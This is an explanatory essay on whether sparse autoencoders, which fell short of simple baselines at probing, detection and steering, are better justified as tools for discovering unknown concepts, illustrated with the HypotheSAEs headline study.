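# Giving a refuted alignment method a new use: real value or a defence of its reputation?

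## What it means to give a refuted method a new use

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that splits a language model's internal state into many components, in the hope that each will match one concept a person could name. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried using sparse autoencoders to detect harmful intent in users' requests, but a linear probe, a far simpler classifier, did better. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) defend the method in *Position*, arguing that its strength is finding concepts nobody had named beforehand.

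AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. Proponents of methods in this field have repeatedly responded to bad test results, from their own tests or other people's, by proposing a different task for the method or for part of it. Here, a method's "headline aim" is the task it was first promoted for, and "repurposing" is the move to a different one. Repurposing can be reasonable, since plenty of tools turn out to be good for something their makers did not have in mind. It can also be a way of never admitting that a research programme failed. Proponents give the same reply in both cases, so only the evidence behind it can distinguish them.

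### The argument and its four forms

Written out, the reply has three premises:

1. The method failed at task A.
2. Success at task B does not depend on success at task A.
3. The method is useful at task B.

The conclusion is that the method's failure at A is no reason to stop using it for B. This doesn't imply that B matters as much as A did. Peng and colleagues concede that a reader who thinks the important problems all involve known concepts can accept their distinction and still see no case for more work on sparse autoencoders.

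Repurposing comes in four forms:

- The whole method moves to a new task. Sparse autoencoders go from detecting a concept that the researcher specifies to proposing concepts, for example ones that predict which headlines people click on.
- One component survives without the rest. Contrast-consistent search is a way to train a detector of truth without labels, and researchers who dropped its training rule went on using its pairs of opposed statements.
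- The method stays only as a baseline. Papers on newer truth detectors report the score of contrast-consistent search for comparison.
- The quantity that the method computes gets a new interpretation. Influence functions were meant to predict how a model would change if one retrained it without a given example, and researchers now read the same numbers as the answer to a different question.

These uses need different kinds of support. A surviving component has to work without the parts that failed. A baseline should take few resources to run and be well understood, but it doesn't have to perform well. A reinterpreted quantity needs an argument, usually a mathematical one, that it tracks what it is now meant to measure.

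Someone who gives a refuted method a new use concedes that it fails at its original task, at least for now, and must show that it does the new one well. Other replies to a bad result still defend the method at its original task. A defender might argue that the test measured the wrong thing, that the original claim was narrower than critics supposed, or that a better version will pass. For example, a commenter called the harmful-intent test unfair because it started from a human concept rather than one of the model's own.

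### Activations, directions and probes

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In GPT-2-XL, an older and fairly small model, each list has 1,600 entries. Suppose instead that each list has only four, and that one token's list is x = (5, 1, 5, 2).

One can picture such a list as an arrow in a space with one dimension per entry. Much interpretability research assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) splits this assumption into two claims: a combination of concepts appears as the sum of their directions, and a stronger presence of a concept appears as a longer step along its direction. The claim that every concept works this way is false for some models, but the claim that some concepts do is much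 better supported.

A linear probe tests for one such direction. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the tool. A researcher collects texts with and without some property, records the activations, and fits one weight per entry so that the weighted sum w · x + b is high when the property is present and low when it is absent. With the weights (½, −½, ½, −½) and b = 0, the toy token scores 3.5. A probe that classifies well shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it, so Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, place a successful probe near the bottom of their scale of claims about what a network represents.

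Claims further up that scale require an intervention. A common one is steering, in which the researcher adds a direction to the activations while the model is writing and looks at what changes. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) recorded a model's activations on "Love" and on "Hate", subtracted the second set from the first, and added the difference while the model continued the prompt "I hate you because". The model produced an insult without steering and a declaration of love with it. Adding a direction for weddings at the best layer raised the rate at which GPT-2-XL brought up weddings from about 2% to more than 90%.

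A classifier can score well by relying on features unrelated to what it is meant to detect. In an early version of the harmful-intent data, the harmful examples were all instructions and only the harmless ones included questions, so a probe could have done well by detecting question marks. An out-of-distribution test guards against this by using data that differ systematically from the training data. Smith and colleagues trained their probes on prompts with some jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse) and tested them on prompts with different jailbreaks.

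A good score means little without a baseline, which is a method for the same task that is simpler or uses fewer resources. A new method has to beat the baseline to justify its added complexity or resource use. When the task is to uncover something hidden, researchers also need a way to know the right answer. They therefore build model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw, and check whether the method finds it.

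### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers have to choose the property a probe looks for, but a sparse autoencoder learns its directions from unlabelled activations. The claim that it can discover things depends on this.

The design addresses the puzzle that neurons, the single entries of an activation list, tend to respond to several unrelated things. A leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. This works only if few of the concepts are present at once. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) therefore looks for a set of directions such that adding a few of them together rebuilds any given activation list.

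Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the standard equations. An encoder turns the activations $x$ into a longer list $z$, and a decoder turns $z$ back into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

The $W$ terms are matrices of learned weights, the $b$ terms are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of $z$ is a latent, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that latent's direction. The full set of directions is the dictionary. (Many papers say "feature" for latent, but people also use that word for several other things.) Training minimises

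$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

where the left-hand term punishes bad reconstruction and the right-hand term, the summed size of the latents times a constant λ, makes it expensive to have many of them active. The penalty has the side effect of shrinking every active latent towards zero. Gao and colleagues therefore prefer a rule called TopK, which keeps the k largest latents and sets the rest to zero:

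$$z = \text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}))$$

Training then needs only the reconstruction error.

This example reuses the toy token x = (5, 1, 5, 2), with six latents, k = 2 and all offsets at zero. The encoder scores each latent by multiplying its direction with x entry by entry and adding the results.

| Latent | Direction | Score | After TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (½, ½, ½, ½) | 6.5 | 6.5 |
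| 2 | (½, −½, ½, −½) | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 3 | (½, ½, −½, −½) | −0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | (½, −½, −½, ½) | 0.5 | 0 |
| 5 | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 2 | 0 |

The decoder adds 6.5 times direction 1 to 3.5 times direction 2 and gets (5, 1.5, 5, 1.5). The second and fourth entries are each off by a half, so the squared error is 0.5. If latent 1 fired on French text and latent 2 on recipes, a researcher would guess that the token came from a recipe written in French. Latent 2 has the same direction as the probe above, but here nobody supplied labels.

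Real dictionaries are much bigger, and they still lose information. Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations. When they replaced those activations with the dictionary's reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its compute.

### How latents get their descriptions

A freshly trained dictionary is a numbered list of unnamed directions, too long for people to label by hand, so a language model labels them. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* applied this idea to neurons in 2023, using GPT-4 to describe each of GPT-2's 307,200 neurons. The great majority of the descriptions scored poorly. According to Peng and colleagues, latents are much easier to describe faithfully.

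Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe the procedure in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They run 10 million tokens of text through the model and record where each latent fires. For each latent, they show an explainer model 40 snippets of 32 tokens, with the activating words marked, and ask for an explanation. In their worked example, the snippets include "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat", and the explainer describes the activating words as prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, often a return or reversal. A scoring model then uses this description to guess which of a mix of new snippets activate the latent. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, tests each latent on 14 passages, ten random and four chosen for their high activation, and uses the accuracy of the guesses as the score.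 Paulo and colleagues estimate that writing the descriptions costs only $200 per million latents.

The choice of snippets strongly affects the description. Snippets that activate a latent most strongly tend to yield a precise description that misses the latent's weaker uses, while snippets sampled from its whole activation range can yield a description too broad to mean anything. The score does not always catch such errors. Gao and colleagues mention a unit that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but a description covering every instance of "stop" still scored well. *SAEExplainer* (2026) attributes invented descriptions to the lack of a feedback loop that would let the explainer learn from its mistakes.

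A deeper problem is that a description can fairly summarise the texts that activate a direction and still reveal nothing about how the model works. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders whose directions had to stay close to their random starting values. The descriptions of these directions scored 0.87, against 0.90 for ordinary sparse autoencoders. Shi and colleagues recount a similar result with human readers, in which annotators looked at the sentences that most activated a given direction in the language model BERT. The annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for BERT's own coordinates and 82% of the sets for random directions, but in only 14% of sets of random sentences. This matters for the proposed new use because discovery is meant to produce descriptions, whereas a detector can run on numbers alone.

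### Which evidence bears on which premise

The easiest premise to establish is that the method failed at its main aim, since this takes only a fair test with a decent baseline. For sparse autoencoders, the harmful-intent result is one of several negative results. Peng and colleagues accept these results but note that newer ones on known concepts look better.

Whether a failure at detection also counts against discovery depends on why detection failed. Peng and colleagues suggest that a reconstruction contains less information than the original activations, so a classifier that works from latents starts at a disadvantage. That could lower accuracy without making the list of concepts worse. Smith and colleagues consider the possibility that the sparse autoencoders never properly learned the concept of harmful intent, in which case someone browsing the dictionary with no concept in mind would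 not find it either. They also consider that the model may not represent harmful intent as a basic concept, which would mean the dictionary is working as intended. They guess that several causes are at work.

Other evidence suggests that gaps are common. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* reports that, more often than not, no small set of latents matches the concept a practical task needs. For example, sparse autoencoders trained on ordinary text generally lacked latents for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chats had them. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some common and most rare. Three of the four autoencoder designs they tried recovered only 7–9% of the directions, almost all of them common, while accounting for about 71% of the variance in the data. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Artificial data may be a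 poor guide to real models, but a bias towards common directions is a problem for a tool meant to find things nobody thought to look for.

Peng and colleagues have a good answer to part of this. In discovery, a latent only suggests a concept. The researcher can then label the data for that concept directly and check whether the pattern holds, after which the latent no longer matters. An unreliable latent therefore does less damage here than in a detector. But researchers can only check concepts that the dictionary proposes, so they cannot recover the missing ones this way. Independence therefore looks plausible for wrong suggestions but doubtful for omissions. A partial list may still be quite useful, provided nobody mistakes it for a complete one.

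A success story doesn't show that a method is useful at its new task, because another method might do the same job. Smith and colleagues made a real discovery when they noticed the question-mark flaw in their data by looking at latents. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods without a sparse autoencoder could also find spurious patterns of this sort. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they describe being "initially tricked by promising results" that disappeared once they had tried hard to find a strong baseline. Peng and colleagues can point to a comparison on text data in which a sparse autoencoder produced better hypotheses than the alternatives, which included prompting a language model. A commenter under the post by Smith and colleagues, who likes sparse autoencoders for a first look at a model or dataset,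 was still unsure that they generate hypotheses better than techniques that need neither access to a model's internals nor a large upfront expense.

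## Sparse autoencoders: the failed tests and the argument for discovery instead

Early proponents of sparse autoencoders hoped to use them for much more than discovery. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) applied the method to a one-layer language model. They wrote that a good dictionary would let people tell when each latent is active and how it affects later computation, and that its latents would together account for much of what the layer does. With such a dictionary, a researcher could monitor a model for a particular latent, change its behaviour predictably by altering a latent's value, or show which properties of an input the model had used. Monitoring and behaviour change both start from a concept that someone has already chosen.

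The most ambitious hope was that the latents would be the model's own concepts, complete and cleanly separated. By 2025 Smith and colleagues thought existing dictionaries were clearly far from this, and they doubted that a single true set of concepts existed. An imperfect dictionary might still be useful, though, and many people expected an unsupervised method to find things in a model that nobody had anticipated. So the team asked whether sparse autoencoders could already compete with good baselines on a practical task that a person could describe without mentioning interpretability.

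### Harmful intent in Gemma 2 9B

The model was Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google with 9 billion parameters. For training data, Smith and colleagues combined harmful requests from the HarmBench dataset with ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. They wrapped some harmful requests in jailbreaks, such as a role-play in which the model is a character in a coming-of-age show. They also buried some harmful text in innocent tasks, such as counting its words, so that a classifier couldn't succeed by spotting nasty vocabulary. The out-of-distribution set came from other datasets and used other wrappings, including a request to repeat the text in capitals. There were 4,046 training prompts and 3,850 out-of-distribution ones.

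The team thought sparse autoencoders would have their best chance on the out-of-distribution set. A linear probe puts a weight on every entry of the activations, so it has many ways to fit accidental patterns in the training data. A probe that uses only one latent, or a handful, has far fewer ways to do so. If those latents matched the model's own concepts, the probe should detect harmful intent and little else.

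Instead, the linear probe generalized better. AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect classifier gets 1. The linear probe's AUROC was 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 out of distribution. Probes on a single latent couldn't even fit the training data. Probes on about 20 latents fit it and handled new prompts of the same kind, but did distinctly worse than the linear probe when the jailbreaks changed.

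The dictionaries themselves were an obvious possible cause of the gap, because their training data contained no conversations written by the chat model. They came from Gemma Scope, a collection Google DeepMind had already released. The team trained them further on chats, but this closed only about half the gap. Training new dictionaries on chats from scratch worked no better.

The team also trained linear probes on the dictionaries' reconstructions instead of on the original activations. This lowered AUROC by less than 0.003 on familiar kinds of prompt, but out of distribution it lowered AUROC by 0.048 with the original dictionaries and 0.039 with the chat-trained ones. The reconstructions had evidently lost some information about harmful intent, and the loss mattered mostly when the data shifted.

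### A wider set of probing tasks

A single task could be unlucky. Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no classification datasets, with questions such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a named athlete plays basketball. They expected sparse autoencoders to lose when data were plentiful, because the latents preserve less than the original activations. Their hope lay in harder conditions, where a short list of meaningful latents might steer a classifier away from bad solutions and make up for the lost information. They tried four such conditions:

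- few training examples, down to two
- unbalanced classes, with as little as 5% of the data in one of them
- wrong labels, for up to half of the examples
- test data that differed systematically from the training data, for example through translation into another language

For most of the comparisons, they used a procedure they call the "quiver of arrows". Suppose a practitioner has five ordinary classification methods, picks the one that does best on validation data, and measures its score on test data. The practitioner then repeats the process with probes on latents added to the options. The change in test score measures what sparse autoencoders add for that practitioner. This avoids the mistake of trying many dictionaries and reporting whichever happened to score best on the test set.

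With plentiful, balanced data, the procedure picked a latent-based probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. There was no meaningful gain with scarce data or unbalanced classes either. The procedure doesn't work when the validation labels are wrong or the test data have shifted, so in those cases the team compared a latent-based probe directly with logistic regression, a standard linear probe, which again did better. One latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the prompts into French, because it did not fire on the French phrase at all.

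This contradicted an earlier report from Anthropic, in which latent-based probes had slightly outperformed linear ones at detecting biology-related misuse. The Anthropic probes took each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When they copied the Anthropic approach on 60 datasets, the share on which latent-based probes did better rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. When they also let the baseline use the whole prompt, through a probe that learns which tokens to attend to, the share fell to 8.7%, so much of the apparent advantage had come from a weak baseline.

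### Detection and steering in AxBench

The third big test, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), added steering. It compared about a dozen methods on two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. For each layer tested, it drew 500 concepts from the published descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, so every concept had a latent that was supposed to represent it. A language model wrote 144 training examples for each concept. The detection test included passages that used a related word in the wrong sense.

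For steering, each method had to make the model work the concept into its answer to an ordinary instruction. A language model rated the answer from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, whether it followed the instruction and whether it read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these ratings:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, and if any rating is zero, so is the overall score. A response that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge in every sentence but doesn't address the question therefore scores zero.

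| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of further training | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder, latent chosen by description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, latent chosen with labelled data | 0.917 | 0.157 |
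| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Difference-in-means is a very simple method. It averages the activations on texts with a concept, subtracts the average on texts without it, and uses the result as the concept's direction. It had the highest average detection score and also steered better than sparse autoencoders, though prompting steered far better than either. Linear probes were excellent detectors but steered worse than sparse autoencoders, so a direction that detects a concept well does not necessarily work well for producing it.

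The two sparse autoencoder rows differ in how Wu and colleagues chose the latent for each concept. Relying on the published descriptions gave a poor detection score of 0.695. Using labelled examples to find the best latent raised the score to 0.917, slightly better than a classifier that just counts words. Much of the detection failure therefore came from descriptions that did not match what the latents respond to. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that the descriptions tend to be about particular words and to miss more abstract ideas. This explanation is awkward for anyone who wants to use sparse autoencoders for discovery, because the descriptions are what discovery is supposed to produce.

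### Google DeepMind's change of priorities

Smith and colleagues changed course because other groups working on probing, steering and removing dangerous knowledge from models were getting similar results, while most of the successes with proper baselines involved fairly simple concepts or contrived settings. Their own harmful-intent results alone would not have persuaded them. They argued that a single failure means little when nobody knows which tasks suit the method, but that the failures together count as evidence, because if sparse autoencoders were a big step forward, "it should not be so hard" to find tasks where they do better than other methods.

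In March 2025 the team announced that it was deprioritising fundamental research on sparse autoencoders in favour of topics such as comparing models and studying models trained to deceive. It speculated that the field had over-invested in the method, but did not abandon it and expected it to remain useful for exploring puzzling behaviour.

The three tests are not fully independent, because they all relied heavily on Gemma Scope dictionaries for models of at most 9 billion parameters. A flaw particular to Gemma Scope could have worsened several results at once. However, Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their main results with a different set of dictionaries on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B.

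It is also unclear whether probing was the right test. The interpretability researcher Sam Marks argued that even a flawless dictionary might not produce probes that generalise much better than ordinary ones. A commenter under *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* gave two possible reasons. The model may not represent the target concept as a direction at the chosen layer. A perfect dictionary then won't contain the concept, but a linear probe can still work by combining many weakly related directions. Or the concept may be made up of hundreds of simpler ones, too many for a probe limited to a few latents.

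A commenter in the same thread concedes that the results matter little to people who only wanted unsupervised discovery. The commenter adds that the results are consistent with sparse autoencoders faithfully capturing the model's own concepts, which aren't the concepts people want. On that reading, the theory behind the method still holds, but the method loses much of its practical value.

### Concepts as inputs and concepts as outputs

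Peng and colleagues turned the concession into a general claim. They argue that sparse autoencoders have disappointed on tasks where the researcher names a concept and the method has to do something with it, such as detection, steering and the removal of knowledge. In their view, the method has done well when the researcher has a question, such as what makes people click on a headline, and the concept is the answer.

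A concept counts as "unknown" here if the researcher could not have said beforehand that it was the one that predicts clicks, even if the concept itself is familiar, like surprise. This makes the claim broader than it might sound, because discovery then includes any search whose answer is a concept, however ordinary.

Peng and colleagues rely mainly on two projects for evidence. One is HypotheSAEs, which proposes explanations for patterns in text data and did better than several alternatives. The other is work by Anthropic researchers on how a model reaches particular outputs, using close relatives of sparse autoencoders. When the model was asked to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", latents for "rabbit" and for words rhyming with "it" were active before it began the second line. This suggested that the model had planned the rhyme, and experiments that changed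 the activations confirmed it. It would be hard to guess in advance which latents to look for. But Peng and colleagues report no comparison between this analysis and a simpler method, so this example shows that discovery is possible, but not that sparse autoencoders are the best way to do it.

Their explanation of the pattern has two supports: the information lost in reconstruction weakens detection, and later checks protect discovery from bad latents.

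Google DeepMind's probes on reconstructions support the point about lost information, at least out of distribution, but lost information is an incomplete explanation in general. Discarding information can help a classifier when examples are scarce and most of the information is irrelevant, which is why Kantamneni and colleagues had expected latents to do well in difficult conditions. The latents failed to help there too, so they must have been a poor selection for these tasks as well as an incomplete one. In *AxBench*, better selection from the same dictionary recovered most of the gap, so lost information can't explain all the damage done by the bad descriptions. For steering, Peng and colleagues offer a different reason. Developers train chat models to follow instructions, so prompting is very hard to beat.

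The stronger support for discovery is that hypotheses can be checked afterwards, so a latent that misses a third of the headlines about protests can still usefully suggest that protests matter for clicks. The check has to use data that played no part in the search, because someone who screens thousands of latents for a correlation with clicks will find some by luck.

### A line drawn after the results

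Peng and colleagues first published their argument in June 2025, after all the results it tries to explain. Among a dozen results, one can usually find some property that the successes share and the failures lack. Smith and colleagues had already mentioned hypothesis generation and model auditing as promising, so the distinction wasn't purely post hoc. But other properties divide the same results nearly as well. The failures come from studies built around strong baselines, and at least one of the two main successes has no meaningful baseline. Telling these explanations apart requires discovery tasks on which somebody tried hard to make a simple method work.

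Peng and colleagues describe the study by Kantamneni and colleagues as limited to known concepts. That is true of its 113 classification tasks, but Kantamneni's team also used latents to look for faults in datasets, where nobody had named the fault in advance.

In one dataset, the task was to tell human writing from ChatGPT's. A latent that fired mostly on full stops and other punctuation separated the two fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.82. The researchers found that this was because ChatGPT's texts were more likely to end in a full stop, and the human ones in a space. They then tried to make the same discovery without a sparse autoencoder, by running an ordinary linear probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text. The probe's highest scores were also on punctuation.

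The other dataset was CoLA, a standard collection of sentences labelled by people as grammatical or ungrammatical. A latent that seemed to respond to bad grammar kept firing on sentences labelled grammatical, and many of them really were ungrammatical. The team had three language models judge 1,000 sentences, and the majority vote differed from a quarter of the labels. A linear probe trained on the faulty labels also helped identify the mislabelled sentences. The latent was considerably more accurate than the probe on those sentences, presumably because the probe had learned some of the labellers' mistakes.

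So simple methods could make both discoveries, but the researchers first found the faults with latents, and it is easier to work out how to find a fault that is already known. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, Kantamneni and Engels wrote that latents were considerably easier to use, thanks to Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can look up a latent's description and example texts. They also expected their baseline to fail when the suspicious pattern was only the second or third most important one in the data. A linear probe mixes all the patterns into a single direction, while a dictionary lists them separately. This is a good reason to expect dictionaries to have an advantage at discovery, but neither dataset tested it.

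The experience at Google DeepMind was similar. Smith and colleagues weren't sure they would have noticed the question marks in their data with linear probes alone, unless they had read through the prompts. They still thought it plausible that they could have found such flaws without sparse autoencoders, given more time. They also pointed out that this help put sparse autoencoders at a disadvantage in their own comparison, because they trained the linear probes on data that latents had helped to clean.

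### The claim becomes softer

Peng and colleagues titled the June 2025 version of their position paper *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. They shortened this to *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* for the version published at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. In the 2025 abstract, they wrote that this distinction "cleanly separates" the negative results from the positive ones, but they have since removed the word "cleanly". The later version also mentions increasingly good results on known concepts, and in a new section on alternative views, they say they do not intend to rule out more of them.

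The new wording fits the evidence better. It also makes the position harder to refute, since sparse autoencoders can now fail or succeed on known concepts without contradicting it. The claim that they are especially good at discovery could still be wrong, and only comparisons on discovery tasks can test it.

Some of the newer evidence on known concepts is favourable. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, suspected that bad descriptions of the latents had caused much of their poor performance in *AxBench*. They took posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball", and matched latents to the tags instead of asking a language model to describe them. They kept only the 50 best matches and chose a steering strength for each. On several forums, these latents steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as the LoRA baseline had in the original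 benchmark. Prompting also improved with the simpler labels and still worked better than the latents.

The comparison makes sparse autoencoders look somewhat better than they are, because Jørgensen and Hansen chose the concepts for which the dictionary had a good latent. A user who needs to steer towards a particular concept doesn't have that choice. Still, the comparison shows that many latents have the expected effects once they are correctly labelled. The improved labels are less helpful for discovery, because they came from a list of topics that people had already written down. Without such a list, researchers have to use the automatic descriptions that did so badly in *AxBench* and rely on checking to remove the bad ones.

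Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* also reports an advantage in detection. It describes a system that finds personal information in the data handled by AI agents at Rakuten, a Japanese internet company. The developers trained their probes on synthetic data, and those that used latents transferred to real data much better than the others. Smith and colleagues had looked for this kind of advantage and failed to find it. Goodfire is an interpretability company and so has an interest in the outcome, but the result is a reason not to assume that the failure on harmful intent extends to all known concepts.

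The newer evidence is less favourable to the argument for discovery. Besides finding that most designs missed the rarer directions, Korznikov and colleagues showed that their partly random dictionaries scored close to ordinary ones on other tests as well as on descriptions. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 when a few latents had to detect a concept, and 0.73 against 0.72 when researchers edited latents to change specific facts in a model's output.

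In the partly random dictionaries, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. A direction can satisfy this rule and still have a similarity of 0.6 with a meaningful direction unrelated to its starting point. That is high for a space with thousands of dimensions, where two random directions almost always have a similarity close to 0. These dictionaries had therefore probably learned something, though much less freely than the ordinary ones.

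Partly random dictionaries would still be a useful baseline for discovery. Korznikov and colleagues did not test whether latents could suggest answers to an open question. If a partly random dictionary led to answers as good as those from a fully trained sparse autoencoder, the success would be due mostly to the language model that writes the descriptions and to the checks that follow, and much less to the directions the autoencoder had learned.

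## Sparse autoencoders for generating hypotheses about text data

HypotheSAEs, one of the two projects that Peng and colleagues rely on, comes from their own group. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure that takes a collection of texts, each paired with an outcome, and returns short descriptions of what seems to predict the outcome. The outcome might be whether a headline got clicks, how many stars a restaurant review gave, or which party a speaker belonged to.

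The sparse autoencoder here takes text embeddings as input, instead of the activations of a model that someone wants to understand. An embedding is a single list of numbers that a model produces to summarise a whole text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The embedding model is a tool for studying the texts and the people who reacted to them. *Sparse autoencoders for dense text embeddings reveal hierarchical feature sub-structure* had already applied the method to embeddings, and reported that the latents were easier to interpret than those from a language model's activations.

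### From headlines to hypotheses

Upworthy, a website known for attention-grabbing headlines, used to write several headlines for one article and show each visitor one of them at random. Movva and colleagues took the headlines with the highest and lowest click rates from each of these experiments, which gave about 14,000 pairs, and looked for what distinguishes the winners from the losers. They used 8,800 pairs for training, 1,000 for choosing settings and 4,400 for the final test, and made sure that no training headline also appeared in the test set. The method has five steps:

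1. **Embed the texts.** An OpenAI model turns each headline into a list of 1,536 numbers.
2. **Train the sparse autoencoder.** For headlines, the team trained two small ones of the TopK type and pooled their latents. One has 256 latents, with 8 active per headline, and the other has 32, with 4 active, which tends to produce broader concepts.
3. **Select latents.** For each pair, the method subtracts one headline's latent values from the other's and fits a regression that predicts the winner from the differences. The regression has a penalty that pushes most weights to exactly zero, and the method adjusts the penalty until 20 latents remain.
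4. **Describe them.** GPT-4o sees ten headlines that activate a latent strongly and ten that activate it weakly, and names a concept that separates them. It makes three attempts. The method keeps the description that best allows a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, to tell strongly activating texts from weakly activating ones.
5. **Test the descriptions.** GPT-4o-mini reads the held-out headlines and marks which of the 20 descriptions apply to each. A new regression predicts the winner from these marks alone. A description counts as significant if its p-value is below 0.0025, which is the usual 0.05 divided by 20.

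The latents play no part in the last step, so a description that misrepresents its latent can still pass.

Fifteen of the 20 descriptions passed. Movva and colleagues measure each effect with a separation score, which is the average outcome when the concept is present minus the average when it is absent. References to photographs or other images scored +0.26, and references to being surprised or shocked scored +0.16. Questions addressed to the reader scored −0.12, and actions that help a community scored −0.16. Together, the 20 descriptions predicted the winner with an AUROC of 0.69, which leaves much of the difference in clicks unexplained.

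Movva and colleagues also prove a theorem that links the latents to their descriptions. Let Z be the event that a latent fires and Ẑ the event that the described concept is present, and let S be the size of the separation score, for an outcome between 0 and 1. Then

$$S(\hat{Z}) \geq S(Z) - \delta, \qquad \delta = \frac{1 - \min(\text{precision}, \text{recall})}{\min(\Pr[\hat{Z}=0], \Pr[Z=0])}$$

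Precision here is the share of texts containing the concept that also activate the latent, and recall is the share of texts activating the latent that also contain the concept. Most concepts are rare, so the denominator is close to 1. If precision and recall are both 95%, the description's separation score is at most about 0.05 lower than the latent's.

This is a reason to look for predictive latents first and describe them afterwards, but the guarantee is weak for effects as small as these. The descriptions had an average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.84. If that score held across a whole dataset, δ would be at least 0.16, and 14 of the 15 significant effects on headlines are no bigger than that. The evidence for the hypotheses therefore has to come from the held-out test.

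### Comparison with other methods

Movva and colleagues compared HypotheSAEs with three existing methods. BERTopic, a topic model, groups embeddings into clusters, which a language model then labels. NLParam trains a small neural network to predict the outcome and uses a language model to describe the network's units. HypoGeniC prompts a language model with labelled examples to generate hypotheses, then generates new ones from the examples that the current hypotheses predict incorrectly. Each method produced 20 hypotheses for each of three datasets: the headlines, restaurant reviews from Yelp, and speeches from the US Congress of 2005–07.

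| Method | Significant, headlines | Significant, Yelp | Significant, Congress | Cost on Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 | 15 | 15 | $1.29 |
| NLParam | 5 | 11 | 8 | $69.92 |
| BERTopic | 1 | 12 | 10 | $0.19 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 12 | 5 | $11.02 |

HypotheSAEs takes little compute because it can screen a large dataset without querying a language model about every text. HypoGeniC and NLParam query one about every training text, so Movva and colleagues limited them to 20,000 examples on the two larger datasets, which was still far more than either method had used in its original paper.

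Three researchers then rated the significant hypotheses for headlines and Congress. By majority vote, they judged 24 of the 30 hypotheses from HypotheSAEs helpful and 29 interpretable. Twenty-three were both, compared with 7 for BERTopic, the best of the other methods.

The hypotheses also added to the findings of an earlier study of Congress, which had listed 300 short phrases typical of one party or the other. Counts of those phrases predicted a speaker's party with an AUROC of 0.61, which rose to 0.74 when Movva and colleagues added 33 significant hypotheses from a larger run. Hypotheses can be more informative than phrases. For example, the phrase "oil companies" is a sign of a Democratic speaker, but the corresponding hypothesis specifies that the speaker is criticising these companies.

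The comparison has two weaknesses. HypoGeniC, the main prompting baseline, used GPT-4o-mini to generate hypotheses, while HypotheSAEs used the stronger GPT-4o to write its descriptions. The count of significant hypotheses also overstates the number of separate discoveries. Six of the 15 for Yelp are variations on bad service or rude staff, and with 10,000 held-out reviews, a regression can find a separate effect for each of several near-duplicates.

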